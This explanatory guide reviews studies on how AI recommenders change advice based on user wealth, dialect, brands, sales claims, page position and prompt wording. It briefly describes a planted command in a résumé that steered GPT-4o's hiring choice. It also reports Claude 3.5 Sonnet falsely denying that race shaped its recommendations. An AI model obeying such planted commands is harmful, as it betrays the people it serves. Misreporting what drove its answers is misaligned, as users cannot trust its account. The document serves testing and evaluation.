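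The two smallest flight gaps were GPT-5-nano's, at $13, and Qwen3.5-2B's, at $14. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials, but Qwen3.5-2B did so in only 30%. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5-2B was too weak to find the information, but that can't be the whole explanation, because its gap was still only $12 when the prompt contained the full profile. GPT-5-nano's gap rose to $64 in that condition. A tester should therefore record what the model looked up, and also test with the profile in the prompt.

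Compared with the control, personal information raised the price of recommended flights by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for low-income users. For insurance, the price rose by $172 for wealthy users and fell by $14 for low-income users. The researchers interpret this imbalance as upselling, and it persists when they replace prices with percentile ranks in the catalogue. But part of it could be a floor effect. If a model already recommends cheap options when it knows nothing about the user, it has little room to recommend cheaper ones to low-income users, and percentile ranks don't remove that limit.

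The twins isolate wealth well, but the contrast between them is unusually stark because every user is either rich or in financial trouble. Offering a model a profile tool may itself suggest that the profile is relevant. The researchers also ran the models with their own search tools, and this setup may behave differently from a finished shopping service. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product. Anthropic and Google did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

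### Let the model infer the attribute from emails

An assistant that can read a user's inbox may not need a profile to learn about the user. Priyanshu and colleagues gave each Alex ten emails, two for each attribute. The emails had the same subject lines for everyone but different text. Under "Your Annual Tax Filing", for example, a wealthy user had $847,000 in capital gains and a low-income user had $31,400 in wages. The table shows the average flight price gap, in dollars, for three models.

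| What the model could read | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject lines only | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Up to two emails | 68 | 248 | 175 |
| Up to four emails | 53 | 122 | 129 |
| Up to six emails | 37 | 111 | 112 |
| Up to eight emails | 17 | 67 | 83 |
| All ten emails | 23 | 59 | 91 |
| Profile, through a tool | 107 | 198 | 177 |
| Profile, in the prompt | 153 | 136 | 249 |

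The first row is a control in which the models could see only the subject lines of the emails. None of the 13 models had a significant gap there, so the later gaps must come from the text of the emails. No email mentioned flights or how much the user wanted to spend on one.

The gap was widest for these models when they could open only two emails. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97% of these trials. The gap shrank as the models read more, and the researchers suggest that later emails diluted the signal. The design probably exaggerates this dilution because it combines the five attributes freely, so a user with $847,000 in capital gains may also have a notice about Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and advice on avoiding eviction. A real inbox would usually be more consistent, so reading more of it might strengthen the signal. The table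 is poor evidence that giving an assistant more emails makes it safer.

In these examples, the health and life-event emails also contain information about money. The health emails contrast a premium insurance plan with Medicaid, and the life-event emails contrast a second home with eviction advice. Emails show that a model can infer wealth from everyday text, but because they mix wealth with other attributes more than profiles do, it is harder to tell which attribute drives a gap. In the profile tests, blocking the financial attribute removed most of the gap, while blocking the others generally did not.

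### Change how the user writes

Dialect is harder to control because it changes the request itself. Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) compared Southern American English, Indian English and a mixture of Hindi and English in *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*. They gave six open models the names of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants and asked for the best 20. They asked ten questions in each variety, each with 20 different random lists.

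Llama 3.1 70B recommended 3.8 more Indian restaurants when asked in Indian English than in Southern American English, and 5.9 more when asked in a mix of Hindi and English. For the smaller Llama model, the increases were 2.1 and 2.5. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended 3.1 more for Indian English. The larger of OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models showed no significant difference, and the smaller one recommended fewer Indian restaurants for the Hindi-English mix than for Southern American English.

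A second test used products from seven Walmart categories. The Hindi-English questions led Llama 3.1 70B to recommend more sports, home, clothing and exercise products, but the six models together showed no clear pattern. A stereotype could easily explain the extra Indian restaurants. It is harder to see why mixing in Hindi would favour exercise equipment.

The questions differ in more than dialect. One of the Southern questions asks for "down-home restaurants", which already suggests American food, while its Indian English counterpart asks for "proper good restaurants". There is also no standard English version, so we can't tell whether Indian English raised the number of Indian restaurants or Southern English lowered it. The researchers also kept only the answers that listed exactly 20 names. Judging by the degrees of freedom in their restaurant tests, about 300 of 1,200 GPT-OSS answers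 met this requirement, compared with about 1,100 for Llama. The GPT-OSS models may therefore look less sensitive partly because there was less data to test.

Kantharuban and colleagues changed mainly the grammar of the request and found that dialect had a minimal, only occasionally significant effect. Their tasks and models were different, but this supports the suspicion that the content of the restaurant questions partly explains the results of that test. A better test would translate one plain request into each dialect, include a standard English version, and add neutral rewordings within each dialect.

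### Check whether different cues agree

Kantharuban and colleagues also tried a less direct cue, in which the user mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. This shifted recommendations towards places with more people from that group. The effect was consistently significant, but smaller than when the user stated their race.

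Later work suggests that such cues differ in more than strength. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and stated labels in 14.8 million prompts. Three models advised users on whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for and whether an employer had broken the law. The researchers chose questions whose right answer did not depend on the user's race or gender.

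Which group came out ahead often depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least one cue produced results that favoured Black users and another produced results that favoured White users. A tester using a single cue would have contradicted the result from most cues about 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. With so many prompts, however, even a tiny difference can count as a reversal, so these figures don't show that the differences between cues were large.

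One explanation is that some cues barely convey the user's group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified 99% of the users who said they were Black. It identified 9% to 36% from names, depending on the list, about 10% from dialect and under 2% from earlier conversations. OLMo2 7B never guessed that a user was Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice, so the wording itself probably affected its answers without any guess about race.

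Tonneau and colleagues also measured how each cue changed the answers compared with a prompt that had no cue. With the same type of cue, the changes for Black and White users were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98), while the changes for the same group under different types of cue were less similar (0.66). The changes may reflect prompt format more than race, because a note giving the user's name adds the same extra line to everyone's prompt.

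*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) tested cues spread over a conversation. Invented users mentioned details such as a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games, then asked for five films. A matched conversation replaced these details with neutral ones. Recommendations shifted significantly in 31 of 45 combinations of model and implied group. The shift was significant in all five models for cues that suggested a Black user or a child, and in none for cues that suggested a White user.

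When a conversation contained cues for two attributes, the shift was 28 to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate shifts. A tester who wants to know how a model treats older Black users therefore needs to test that combination directly, rather than add the results for older users to the results for Black users.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the topic of a conversation can shift recommendations even when the model infers nothing about the user. A child who talks about playground games may get children's films simply because the subject is children. One way to check would be to add a prompt in which a teacher discusses the same games. If the teacher gets the same films as the child, the topic is the likelier cause.

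### Judge the shift against the request

A model that recommends a better seat to Dana may have correctly guessed what Dana wants. *Et Tu, Brute?* helps separate this kind of personalisation from a fault because its users state four intentions. For flights, they ask for any flight, the cheapest, the most comfortable, or one under $200.

Under the neutral request, personal information moved recommendations for wealthy users up the price ranking by 35.9 percentile points. Recommendations for low-income users moved down by 2.4 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The difference is large but ambiguous, because the user hasn't said what matters to them.

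The request for the cheapest flight removes that ambiguity. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to low-income users, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else. Priyanshu and colleagues at one point describe the $208 as the excess over the cheapest option, but by their own figures it is the difference between the two groups. That difference is the better measure, since a list of five flights has to include more than the cheapest one.

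When users asked for the most comfortable flight, the model recommended more expensive flights to both groups, but a price gap remained. In this case, the model may have failed to follow the low-income users' request. If they asked for comfort and got cheaper, less comfortable flights, the model gave more weight to its estimate of their budget than to their request. Price is only a rough guide to comfort, so a tester would need to check the cabin class and number of stops.

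A $200 limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suggest that a model may interpret "cheapest" as the cheapest flight that suits the user, whereas a number leaves less room for interpretation.

The headline gaps average all four intentions, so they are a poor guide to which model is most at fault. Claude Opus 4.8 had an average gap of $198. If its gap was $20 for the cheapest flight and about zero under the price limit, the gaps for the other two requests must average nearly $390, assuming all these figures come from the same access condition. Most of its average gap would then come from requests that leave some room for personalisation. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a smaller average gap, $177, but departed much further from the request for the cheapest flight. A tester should therefore report each intention separately and include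 at least one request with a clear right answer.

Many recommendations have no such answer. A Black student may want a historically Black university, or may just want a good engineering course. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that a model should use identity when the user signals that it should count, and should disclose its influence in any case. They tested disclosure by asking each chatbot whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. A denial can be false. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered no to Black users, the neighbourhoods it had recommended averaged 17.1% Black residents, compared with 12.5% when the user gave no sign of race. For GPT-4o Mini's university recommendations, the equivalent figures were 11.18% and 11.17%, which is consistent with its denials.

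Ignoring identity altogether also has drawbacks. Kantharuban and colleagues found that the recommendations for users who gave no sign of race closely resembled those for White users, so other users had to reveal more about themselves to get suggestions that reflected their background. Even then, the suggestions could be narrow. When users said they were Black, the neighbourhoods Llama 3.1 70B recommended contained only 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities, while those from Gemini 1.5 Pro contained over half. Yan and colleagues argue that if a conversation suggests the user is a child, recommending suitable films may protect them, and a fix that removed every effect of age would also remove that protection.

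## Change the options on offer

A tester can also keep the traveller the same and change the flights. Suppose the app lists two tickets to Atlanta with the same fare, arrival time and number of stops. One is from a famous airline and the other is from an airline the tester invented. If the app nearly always recommends the famous airline, whichever ticket is listed first, it is biased toward that name. The tester then lowers the invented airline's fare a few dollars at a time. If the app recommends the two airlines equally often once the invented one is $18 cheaper, the famous name has the same effect on its recommendations as an $18 discount.

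Measuring a bias in dollars shows whether it is large enough to matter. A preference for one airline that outweighs an $18 fare difference costs travellers little, but one that outweighs a $300 difference could make the app useless for finding a cheap flight. Bias can also be measured in other units, such as stars or numbers of reviews.

### Find the point where the choice flips

Chu and Hou followed this procedure with skincare. To get brand names with no reputation, they had a model propose some, then dropped any with more than 100 Google results and any that the tested models recognised. The real brand won every trial among otherwise identical products. They then paired it with one invented brand at a time and gave the invented brand a growing advantage in rating, price, number of reviews or ingredients.

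With equal ratings, the invented brand won 6.0% of the time. With a lead of 0.1 stars, the smallest they tried, it won 64.3%. Their figure of 0.075 stars for winning half the time comes from a straight line between those two points:

0.1 × (50 − 6.0) / (64.3 − 6.0) ≈ 0.075 stars

The same calculation gives a price cut of 7.3%, or 1.6 times as many reviews.

The figure of 0.075 stars assumes a straight line between zero and 0.1 stars, with no tests in between. If the models pick whichever product is visibly better, a lead of 0.01 stars might work just as well. "Less than a tenth of a star" is therefore better supported by the data.

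The average lead needed to flip the choice, 0.075 stars, doesn't describe Claude Sonnet. With a lead of 0.1 stars, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% with Claude. Larger leads raised Claude's figure to about 42.5%, where it levelled off, so no lead in the tested range made Claude choose the invented brand most of the time.

Some of Claude's resistance may have little to do with brands. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed models a mock shop with eight products that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose that product 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 15.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. The researchers read the models' explanations and found that some had missed the difference, while others had noticed it but chosen another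 product anyway. These models read screenshots, while Chu and Hou's read text, so the rates don't apply to Chu and Hou's test. But a tester should also try each advantage on two invented brands. If the model often ignores the advantage there too, its failure to switch away from a famous brand is weak evidence of brand bias.

It is also unclear whether the models favour the known name or avoid the unknown one. Chu and Hou argue against a general penalty on unknown names, because such a small advantage overcomes it and the advantage needed depends on the real brand. In a follow-up, a rival needed a lead of about 0.13 stars over Anker for USB cables, but only 0.07 over Duracell for batteries. These results make a large penalty unlikely but are consistent with a small one. A test with two famous brands would help to separate the explanations.

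### Use the curve to price a phrase

Once the tester knows how often each rating lead wins, the same curve can price other changes. In the tests of sales copy, the invented brand won 73.3% of the time with a claim of clinical proof. A lead of 0.1 stars had won 64.3% of the time and a lead of 0.2 stars 76.7%, so the claim was worth

0.1 + 0.1 × (73.3 − 64.3) / (76.7 − 64.3) ≈ 0.17 stars

By the same method, claims of popularity were worth 0.08 stars and warnings of scarce stock 0.01.

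The figure of 0.17 stars is imprecise because the curve is almost flat above 0.2 stars. Chu and Hou's 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 58.9% to 86.7%. The lower end converts to about 0.09 stars, but the upper end has no equivalent because no rating lead won that often. For Claude, the clinical claim's 55% win rate has no equivalent either, because it was higher than the win rate for any rating lead.

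The strength of the claim also mattered, in different ways. The mild version mentioned input from dermatologists, the moderate one cited a clinical trial, and the strong one added a Stanford laboratory and an award. The table shows how often the invented brand was chosen.

| Model | Mild | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 13.8% | 55.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.0% | 68.8% | 92.5% |
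| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 99.3% | 100% |

A tester who tried only the strong version would have concluded that Claude was almost immune to such claims.

A phrase also has less effect when rivals use it. Chu and Hou returned to lists of ten and gave the clinical claim to a growing number of the nine invented brands. When one invented brand had the claim, the models recommended the real brand 19.8% of the time. This rose to 55.0% when three had it and 93.8% when all nine did. By then the claim no longer distinguished one invented brand from another, so most recommendations went back to the familiar real brand.

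Testers also need to know which options reach the model. Many services run a search and pass only the top results to the model. In a small experiment, Chu and Hou added a search step that picked the five products whose descriptions best matched the request. In 179 trials without the clinical claim, the real brand was never among the five, so the model could not recommend it. When the search passed on all ten products, the model recommended the real brand every time. Testing the model alone would have given very misleading results for the service with the five-product search.

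### Check the range of quality

Chu and Hou also report that brand explained only 1.2% of the variation in how models ranked products, compared with 82.4% for rating, price and reviews. The range of products they chose explains how brand's share could be so small when one brand won every trial, as the average ranks show (1 is best and 10 is worst).

| Quality of specifications | Real brand | Invented brand |
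|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Low | 9.61 | 9.98 |

High-quality products ranked first and low-quality ones ranked last under either name, so brand could hardly affect their positions. For medium-quality products, using the real name raised the ranking by about four places. Including the high- and low-quality products greatly increases the variation due to quality, which shrinks brand's share of the total variation.

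Brand's share of the variance depends on the tester's list of products as well as on the model. In a rough calculation that counts the six averages equally, brand accounts for about 4% of the variation between them. (The published 1.2% is lower partly because it also counts variation from list position and other sources.) Removing the low-quality row raises brand's share to 28%, although the ranks in the other two rows stay the same. The rank difference at each level of quality is more useful than the share of variance to someone whose shop sells mostly similar products.

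### Build near ties

If a bias shows mainly when options are close, the tester has to control how close they are. Tang and colleagues do this with a rule. They list the criteria that a request sets and let S be the number that an option meets. Every rival must then satisfy

0 < S(best) − S(rival) ≤ ε

The left side guarantees a right answer, and the right side stops it from being too obvious. In the hiring test, each rival misses one of the three criteria, so ε is 1. In shopping, the best product meets every requirement in the query and each rival misses one. The test with academic papers uses reviewers' scores instead, and the best paper averages above 7 while the rivals average between 5 and 6. This gap is harder to compare with the other two because one point from a reviewer is not the same as one unmet requirement.

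They checked the rule by widening the gap, ε, in the hiring test. With ε at 1, GPT-4o picked the best candidate 85.0% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 73.5% when a rival's résumé included an endorsement from an authority, to 71.5% with an irrelevant remark, and to 61.5% with a planted command to choose that rival. With ε at 2, accuracy stayed at 98% or higher whatever they added.

The full benchmark, BiasRecBench, has 200 cases for each of the three tasks, usually with five options per case. Tang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they did not test, write the weaker options. They then added a cue to one of those options. The table shows how much each model's accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the cue suggested quality and when it was irrelevant, such as an author's pledge to help save polar bears.

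| Model | Papers: prestige | Papers: irrelevant | Shopping: popularity | Shopping: irrelevant | Hiring: endorsement | Hiring: irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −32.5 | −2.0 | −24.0 | +5.0 | −20.5 | −19.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −38.0 | +2.0 | −28.5 | −3.5 | −42.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | +3.0 | −19.5 | +7.0 | −8.5 | −10.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −17.0 | −8.0 | −18.5 | −1.5 | −5.5 | −29.0 |

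We give Gemini 3 Pro's loss on popularity as 28.5 points, because its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 55.5%, but Tang and colleagues print 24.5. Their text also gives the largest loss from prestige in the paper task as 32.5 points, while their table shows 38.0.

The irrelevant remarks are a rough baseline for the effect of adding any text at all. In the paper and shopping tasks, they did much less damage than claims of prestige or popularity, so the content of those claims must have mattered. The hiring results are less clear, because an irrelevant remark lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy almost as much as an endorsement did, and lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 more than an endorsement did. For those three models, these results don't show that authority itself was the problem.

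Small differences in these results mean little. Before Tang and colleagues added any cue to the hiring task, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 91.0%, depending on which cue they were about to test. GPT-4o's accuracy without the endorsement was 82.0% in the main experiment and 85.0% in the test of the quality gap. Its accuracy with the endorsement was 73.5% both times, so the losses of 8.5 and 11.5 points differ only because the baselines do. The paper reports averages of three runs but not how much the results vary when the same test is repeated.

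### Ask whether the cue is evidence

A serious objection to calling these effects bias is that the information behind them can be relevant. A product that has sold 100,000 units may well be more reliable than one that has sold 50, and a clinical trial is a good reason to choose a face cream. A model that ignored all such information would often give worse advice.

Tang and colleagues answer this mainly by definition. They count a cue as bias only if adding it doesn't change the option's real quality, and they know it doesn't because they made the cue up. In their frying pan example, DeepSeek-R1 first chose a pan for its three-layer construction and tolerance of high heat. After the researchers added "Best Seller" and "Amazon's Choice" labels to another pan, the model switched to that one and mentioned the labels in its reasoning.

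This answer is only partly convincing. The testers know the label is false, but the model cannot distinguish it from a true one. Giving the label some weight may be sensible reasoning from bad information, especially in a near tie, where even weak evidence can decide the choice. The result still matters to a shop because sellers can invent labels too, but it is better evidence that the model is easy to deceive than that it judges products badly. An operator can tell a model to discount unverified claims, and a warning of this kind did reduce GPT-4o's losses.

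Some of the cues also don't fit the definition. In one version of the hiring test, a model rewrites a weaker candidate's résumé to claim a degree from MIT and a leading role at Google. Education and experience are two of the three criteria, so the candidate may no longer be weaker on paper. Another cue is that the candidate will accept a salary 20% below the market rate, which many employers would care about. The polar bear pledge doesn't have this problem, because it has no bearing on a paper's quality.

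A tester can make the test stricter by stating in the prompt that the shop assigned its labels at random. Popularity labels then carry no information about quality, so recommendations that still follow them are much harder to justify.

### Rewrite the sales copy

Sellers can usually change a product's description more easily than its price or rating. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) tested how such changes affect recommendations, using invented coffee machines, cameras and books. They gave six models a list of ten products in random order and asked for recommendations, 100 times for each setup. Each time, they changed the description of one product, either by adding a sentence written by a marketing expert or by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite it. When Claude rewrote the target's description, it also paraphrased the other nine so that the target would not stand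 out by its length or style.

Claims of popularity and discounts generally helped a product. For coffee machines, the experts' sentence calling a product the most popular choice raised its recommendation rate by an average of 22 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. These averages include only the products whose rate changed significantly (six to ten of the ten tested), so they probably overstate the typical effect.

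Describing a coffee machine as available only to selected customers lowered its recommendation rate by 24 to 30 percentage points. Warning that stock was scarce lowered the rate by 14 to 22 points in the five models with significant changes. Filandrianos and colleagues find this striking because both techniques work well on people, but it looks more like sensible advice than a fault, since the user may not be able to buy the product.

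The result for scarcity also seems to conflict with the skincare test, where the same technique raised the invented brand's average win rate from about 4% to 12%. The models differed widely, with a rate of 32% for GPT-4o-mini but 0% for Claude and 1% for Gemini. The skincare test could hardly have detected harm from a scarcity warning, because a win rate of 4% can't fall much further. A tester can catch effects in both directions by starting with a product that the model recommends about half the time.

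In both studies, a popularity claim made up for a lower rating, but by different amounts. Filandrianos and colleagues lowered a coffee machine's rating until the claim no longer made up for it, which took 0.27 stars with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chu and Hou's figure was 0.08 stars. The studies used different models and wording, but also different product lists. The coffee machines varied in price and features and had ratings from 3.9 to 4.8, so a small change in rating was only one difference among many. The skincare products were otherwise identical. The size of the rating drop that a claim can offset therefore depends on how much a star matters in that particular list, and testers shouldn't compare these figures across studies as if a star always had the same value.

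Halving the actual price significantly raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recommendation rate for two of the ten coffee machines, by an average of 8.5 points. Advertising a discount, typically of about 26%, without lowering the price significantly raised the rate for six, by an average of 12.7 points. However, the user had not mentioned a budget, and a very low price can also suggest poor quality.

These effects were weaker on real Amazon listings for laptops and dog toys. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, popularity claims significantly helped only three of ten laptops, raising their rates from 12% to 30%, 2% to 13%, and 12% to 32%. Real descriptions are longer, and many already contain persuasive language, so one more claim stands out less. Persuasive claims also have less effect when the request is specific. When the researchers asked for products under $200, the models tended to sort by price and ignore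 almost everything else.

### Vary everything at once

In their main experiment, Allouah and colleagues changed the features of a shop page all at once, because a real page of search results has many features and changing them one at a time is slow. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight types of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. In each version, they shuffled the positions of eight products, slightly changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and gave some of them labels at random. They then showed each version to a model, which bought one product for "a typical person".

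Because the changes were random, a statistical model can separate their effects. It gives each product a score U, which is the sum of a weight for every feature, and assumes that the chance of buying product j is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k), summing over all eight products

Because the score includes the logarithm of the price, a seller whose product gains a feature with weight b could multiply its price by exp(b / |b_price|) without losing sales. For Claude Sonnet 4, the weights were 1.224 for the top row and −1.623 for price, which gives a factor of about 2.13. The table shows these price equivalents, calculated from the published weights.

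| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

Position is the clearest bias here, because the shop shuffled the products and a place on the page has nothing to do with quality. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the far left column, Claude the two middle columns and Gemini the right-hand side. Claude was about five times as likely to buy a product from the top middle of the page as the same product from the bottom right corner. Strong position effects remained when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, so page layout can't fully explain them.

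Like a bestseller badge, the "Overall Pick" label might carry information in a real shop, but it carried none in the experiment because Allouah and colleagues assigned it at random. The "Sponsored" result measures only the effect of the label at a given position, not what happens when a shop moves sponsored products to the top or instructs the model to favour them.

The largest price equivalents are rough. The researchers kept their price changes fairly small, so a figure such as +113% is probably outside the range they tested. The formula also gives each feature the same weight whatever the product's quality, but in the skincare ranks a brand name can raise a product four places at medium quality and none at high quality. If a shop needs an accurate price equivalent for one feature, a direct test with near ties is safer. The random design is better for finding which features to test this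 way.

Its results can also go out of date quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

### Test options that the model supplies itself

In all of these tests, the researchers chose the list of options. A chatbot often has to generate the options itself, which gives famous names a further advantage because the model may never mention the alternatives.

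Sato, Ueda and colleagues studied this with medicines in *Large language models show product name convergence in drug recommendations* (*Nature Health*, October 2026). They collected about 880,000 recommendations from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), an announcement from JST, the Japanese agency that supported the research. Wanjek (2026) describes the design in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*. The researchers invented more than 177,000 patients with different social and economic backgrounds, covering 123 disease-drug combinations. Each prompt named the disease and the active ingredient, so the model only had to choose a product. American regulators had approved an average of 5.5 products for each ingredient.

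On average, a single product received 97.5% of the first choices. The favoured products were mostly brand-name drugs and tended to rank high in Google searches and have their own Wikipedia pages. The models also tended to overlook newer products and those doctors prescribe most, and some of their suggestions were no longer on sale (Pace, 2026, *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi*).

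The concentration on one product is strong evidence of a standing preference, and it suggests that the patient's background rarely changed the first choice. The cause is less certain, because search rank and Wikipedia pages correlate with a drug's age, fame and past advertising, so the study can't show which of these matters. The question may also favour brands. Several companies often sell the same generic drug under the name of its ingredient, so a model that has to name a specific product may give the brand because it is the only distinctive name.

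Wanjek reports that replacing the actual mix of prescriptions in the analysis with the models' choices would raise costs by $55.6 million a year, roughly eleven times the original total. The simulation assumes patients receive the exact product the model names, although pharmacists can often substitute a generic. Asking the models for cheaper or generic products shifted the recommendations somewhat, but they remained concentrated on a few products.

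A follow-up could give the models the full list of approved products for each ingredient, with current prices, in random order. If the models still recommended the expensive brand first, the tester could swap its name with a generic's and see whether the recommendation followed the name or the price. If the models no longer recommended the brand first, the main problem would be that they had failed to mention the alternatives, and a shop or hospital could fix much of it by supplying the list.

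## Change the wording and the setting of the request

Suppose a traveller asks the app to choose between a morning and an afternoon flight to Atlanta. The fares are equal and switching is free. In one prompt, the traveller has booked the morning flight and asks whether to change. In the other, the traveller has booked the afternoon flight. If the app advises keeping the booking both times, its recommendation depended on the booking, because both prompts offered the same two flights.

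### Swap what is already in place

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested for status quo bias in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). They wrote 24 policy dilemmas, according to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026). In one, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The researchers varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each plan once as new and once as existing. That makes 24 × 100 × 2 = 4,800 prompts per model, or 28,800 for six models.

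The models advised going ahead with the plan about 70% of the time when it was already in place, but only 34% when it was new, as the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) also reports. In the turbine example, the same chatbot advised against introducing the pause and against repealing it.

DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, says that models were 7.5 times more likely to advise staying the course. That figure is a ratio of odds, while the rate itself only doubled. Even the odds ratio is lower if we calculate it from the two averages:

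(0.70 / 0.30) / (0.34 / 0.66) ≈ 4.5

An odds ratio that compares versions of the same dilemma is usually larger than one based on overall averages, which may explain the difference.

A preference for inaction or a tendency to answer "no" could also make a model appear to favour the status quo. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes tests in which models preferred inaction more strongly than people do, and changed their advice depending on whether a question was framed as "yes" or "no". A model that always answers "no" would reject both introducing a policy and repealing it. A tester can check for this by asking "Should we keep it?" as well as "Should we repeal it?" To separate a preference for the status quo from a preference for inaction, the prompt could describe a policy that will lapse next month unless someone renews it.

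An older design avoids yes/no questions. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), since updated with newer models, gave 24 simulated people four ways to divide a safety budget between highways and cars, and presented each division in turn as the current one. The models considerably preferred whichever division was current, though GPT-4o did so less strongly. A model that only preferred spending on highways would have picked the same division every time.

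Favouring an existing policy can be sensible, because people have planned around it and changing it costs money. The effect also seems to depend on the subject. ScholarPeer reports no strong sign of it in the Waterloo team's questions about recipes and home heating. The models were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to users whose old car was electric, but the researchers call that result tentative. Those users may already have a charger at home, which is a good reason to buy another electric car.

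### Change the kind of answer

A model's preference may show up in one kind of answer but not in another. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models, such as whether a small software team should build on REST or GraphQL, two ways for programs to exchange data. The researchers first made each model choose a side to establish which one it favoured. When asked to argue for a given side, the models argued either one about equally well. When a user facing the decision asked for advice, all six shifted towards the side they favoured, although by very different amounts. Asking the flight app to argue for each airline could therefore miss a preference that affects its recommendations.

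In hiring, changing the question can reverse the apparent direction of a bias, so a test that asks only one question can mislead. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were up to three times more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. But they recommended lower pay for women, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar they recommended for men.

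### Search for wording that favours a target

A tester can write variants by hand or have a program search for wording that produces a chosen result. *LLM Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, 2025) examines how a company that supplies ready-made prompts could use such a search to promote a brand. Some chatbots already suggest questions to users, and websites publish prompts for people to copy.

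The researchers first compared paraphrases, running each prompt 1,000 times on six open models with at most eight billion parameters. They counted how often a brand appeared in the first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each response. Gemma never mentioned Instant Pot in response to one request for a pressure cooker, but always did in response to another. However, the second request mentioned cooking presets and a digital display, which Instant Pot is known for, so the two prompts weren't quite equivalent.

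Replacing single words with synonyms keeps the meaning closer. The search has four steps:

1. List synonyms for words in the original prompt. One prompt had 6,144 possible combinations.
2. List the words that count as a mention of the target, such as "MacBook" and "Apple" for the brand Apple.
3. Score every combination x by how likely the model is to begin its answer with one of the target words T: ℓ(x) = −log P(answer begins with a word in T | x).
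4. Take the combination with the lowest score, run it 1,000 times, and compare the results with those of the original prompt.

Step 3 requires only one short calculation per combination, so the search takes little compute. The step also requires access to the model's probabilities, which is why the researchers used open models.

The largest gain among about 13,000 combinations of prompt, target and model was 78 percentage points, but typical gains were much smaller. Among brands that had appeared in 0.1% to 50% of answers to the original prompt, the average gain was between 0.4 and 2.1 points, depending on the model.

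Some of the synonyms are also awkward. One reworded prompt for a games console replaced "diverse" gaming options with "dissimilar" ones and made two other changes. With this prompt, Llama 3's mentions of Xbox rose by 33 points in the first 64 tokens and by 56 points in longer answers.

Lin and colleagues then showed 845 people either an original or an altered prompt for one of six products, along with a model's answer to it. The altered prompts made people significantly more likely to pick the target brand for four of the products. The share who picked it rose from 25% to 57% for televisions and from 11% to 41% for parcel delivery, but only from 5% to 7% for laptops. People rated the original and altered versions as equivalent in 42 of 48 comparisons of qualities such as clarity and satisfaction. Because the researchers chose prompts with large gains, the study shows that a successful alteration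 can influence people without their noticing, but it doesn't show how often a search will find one.

These gains measure steerability. Let p(w) be the chance that the model recommends a brand when the request has wording w. An estimate of the standing preference averages p(w) over neutral wordings that the tester chose before seeing any results. Steerability is instead the largest gain that a search can find over the original wording w₀:

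G = max p(w) − p(w₀)

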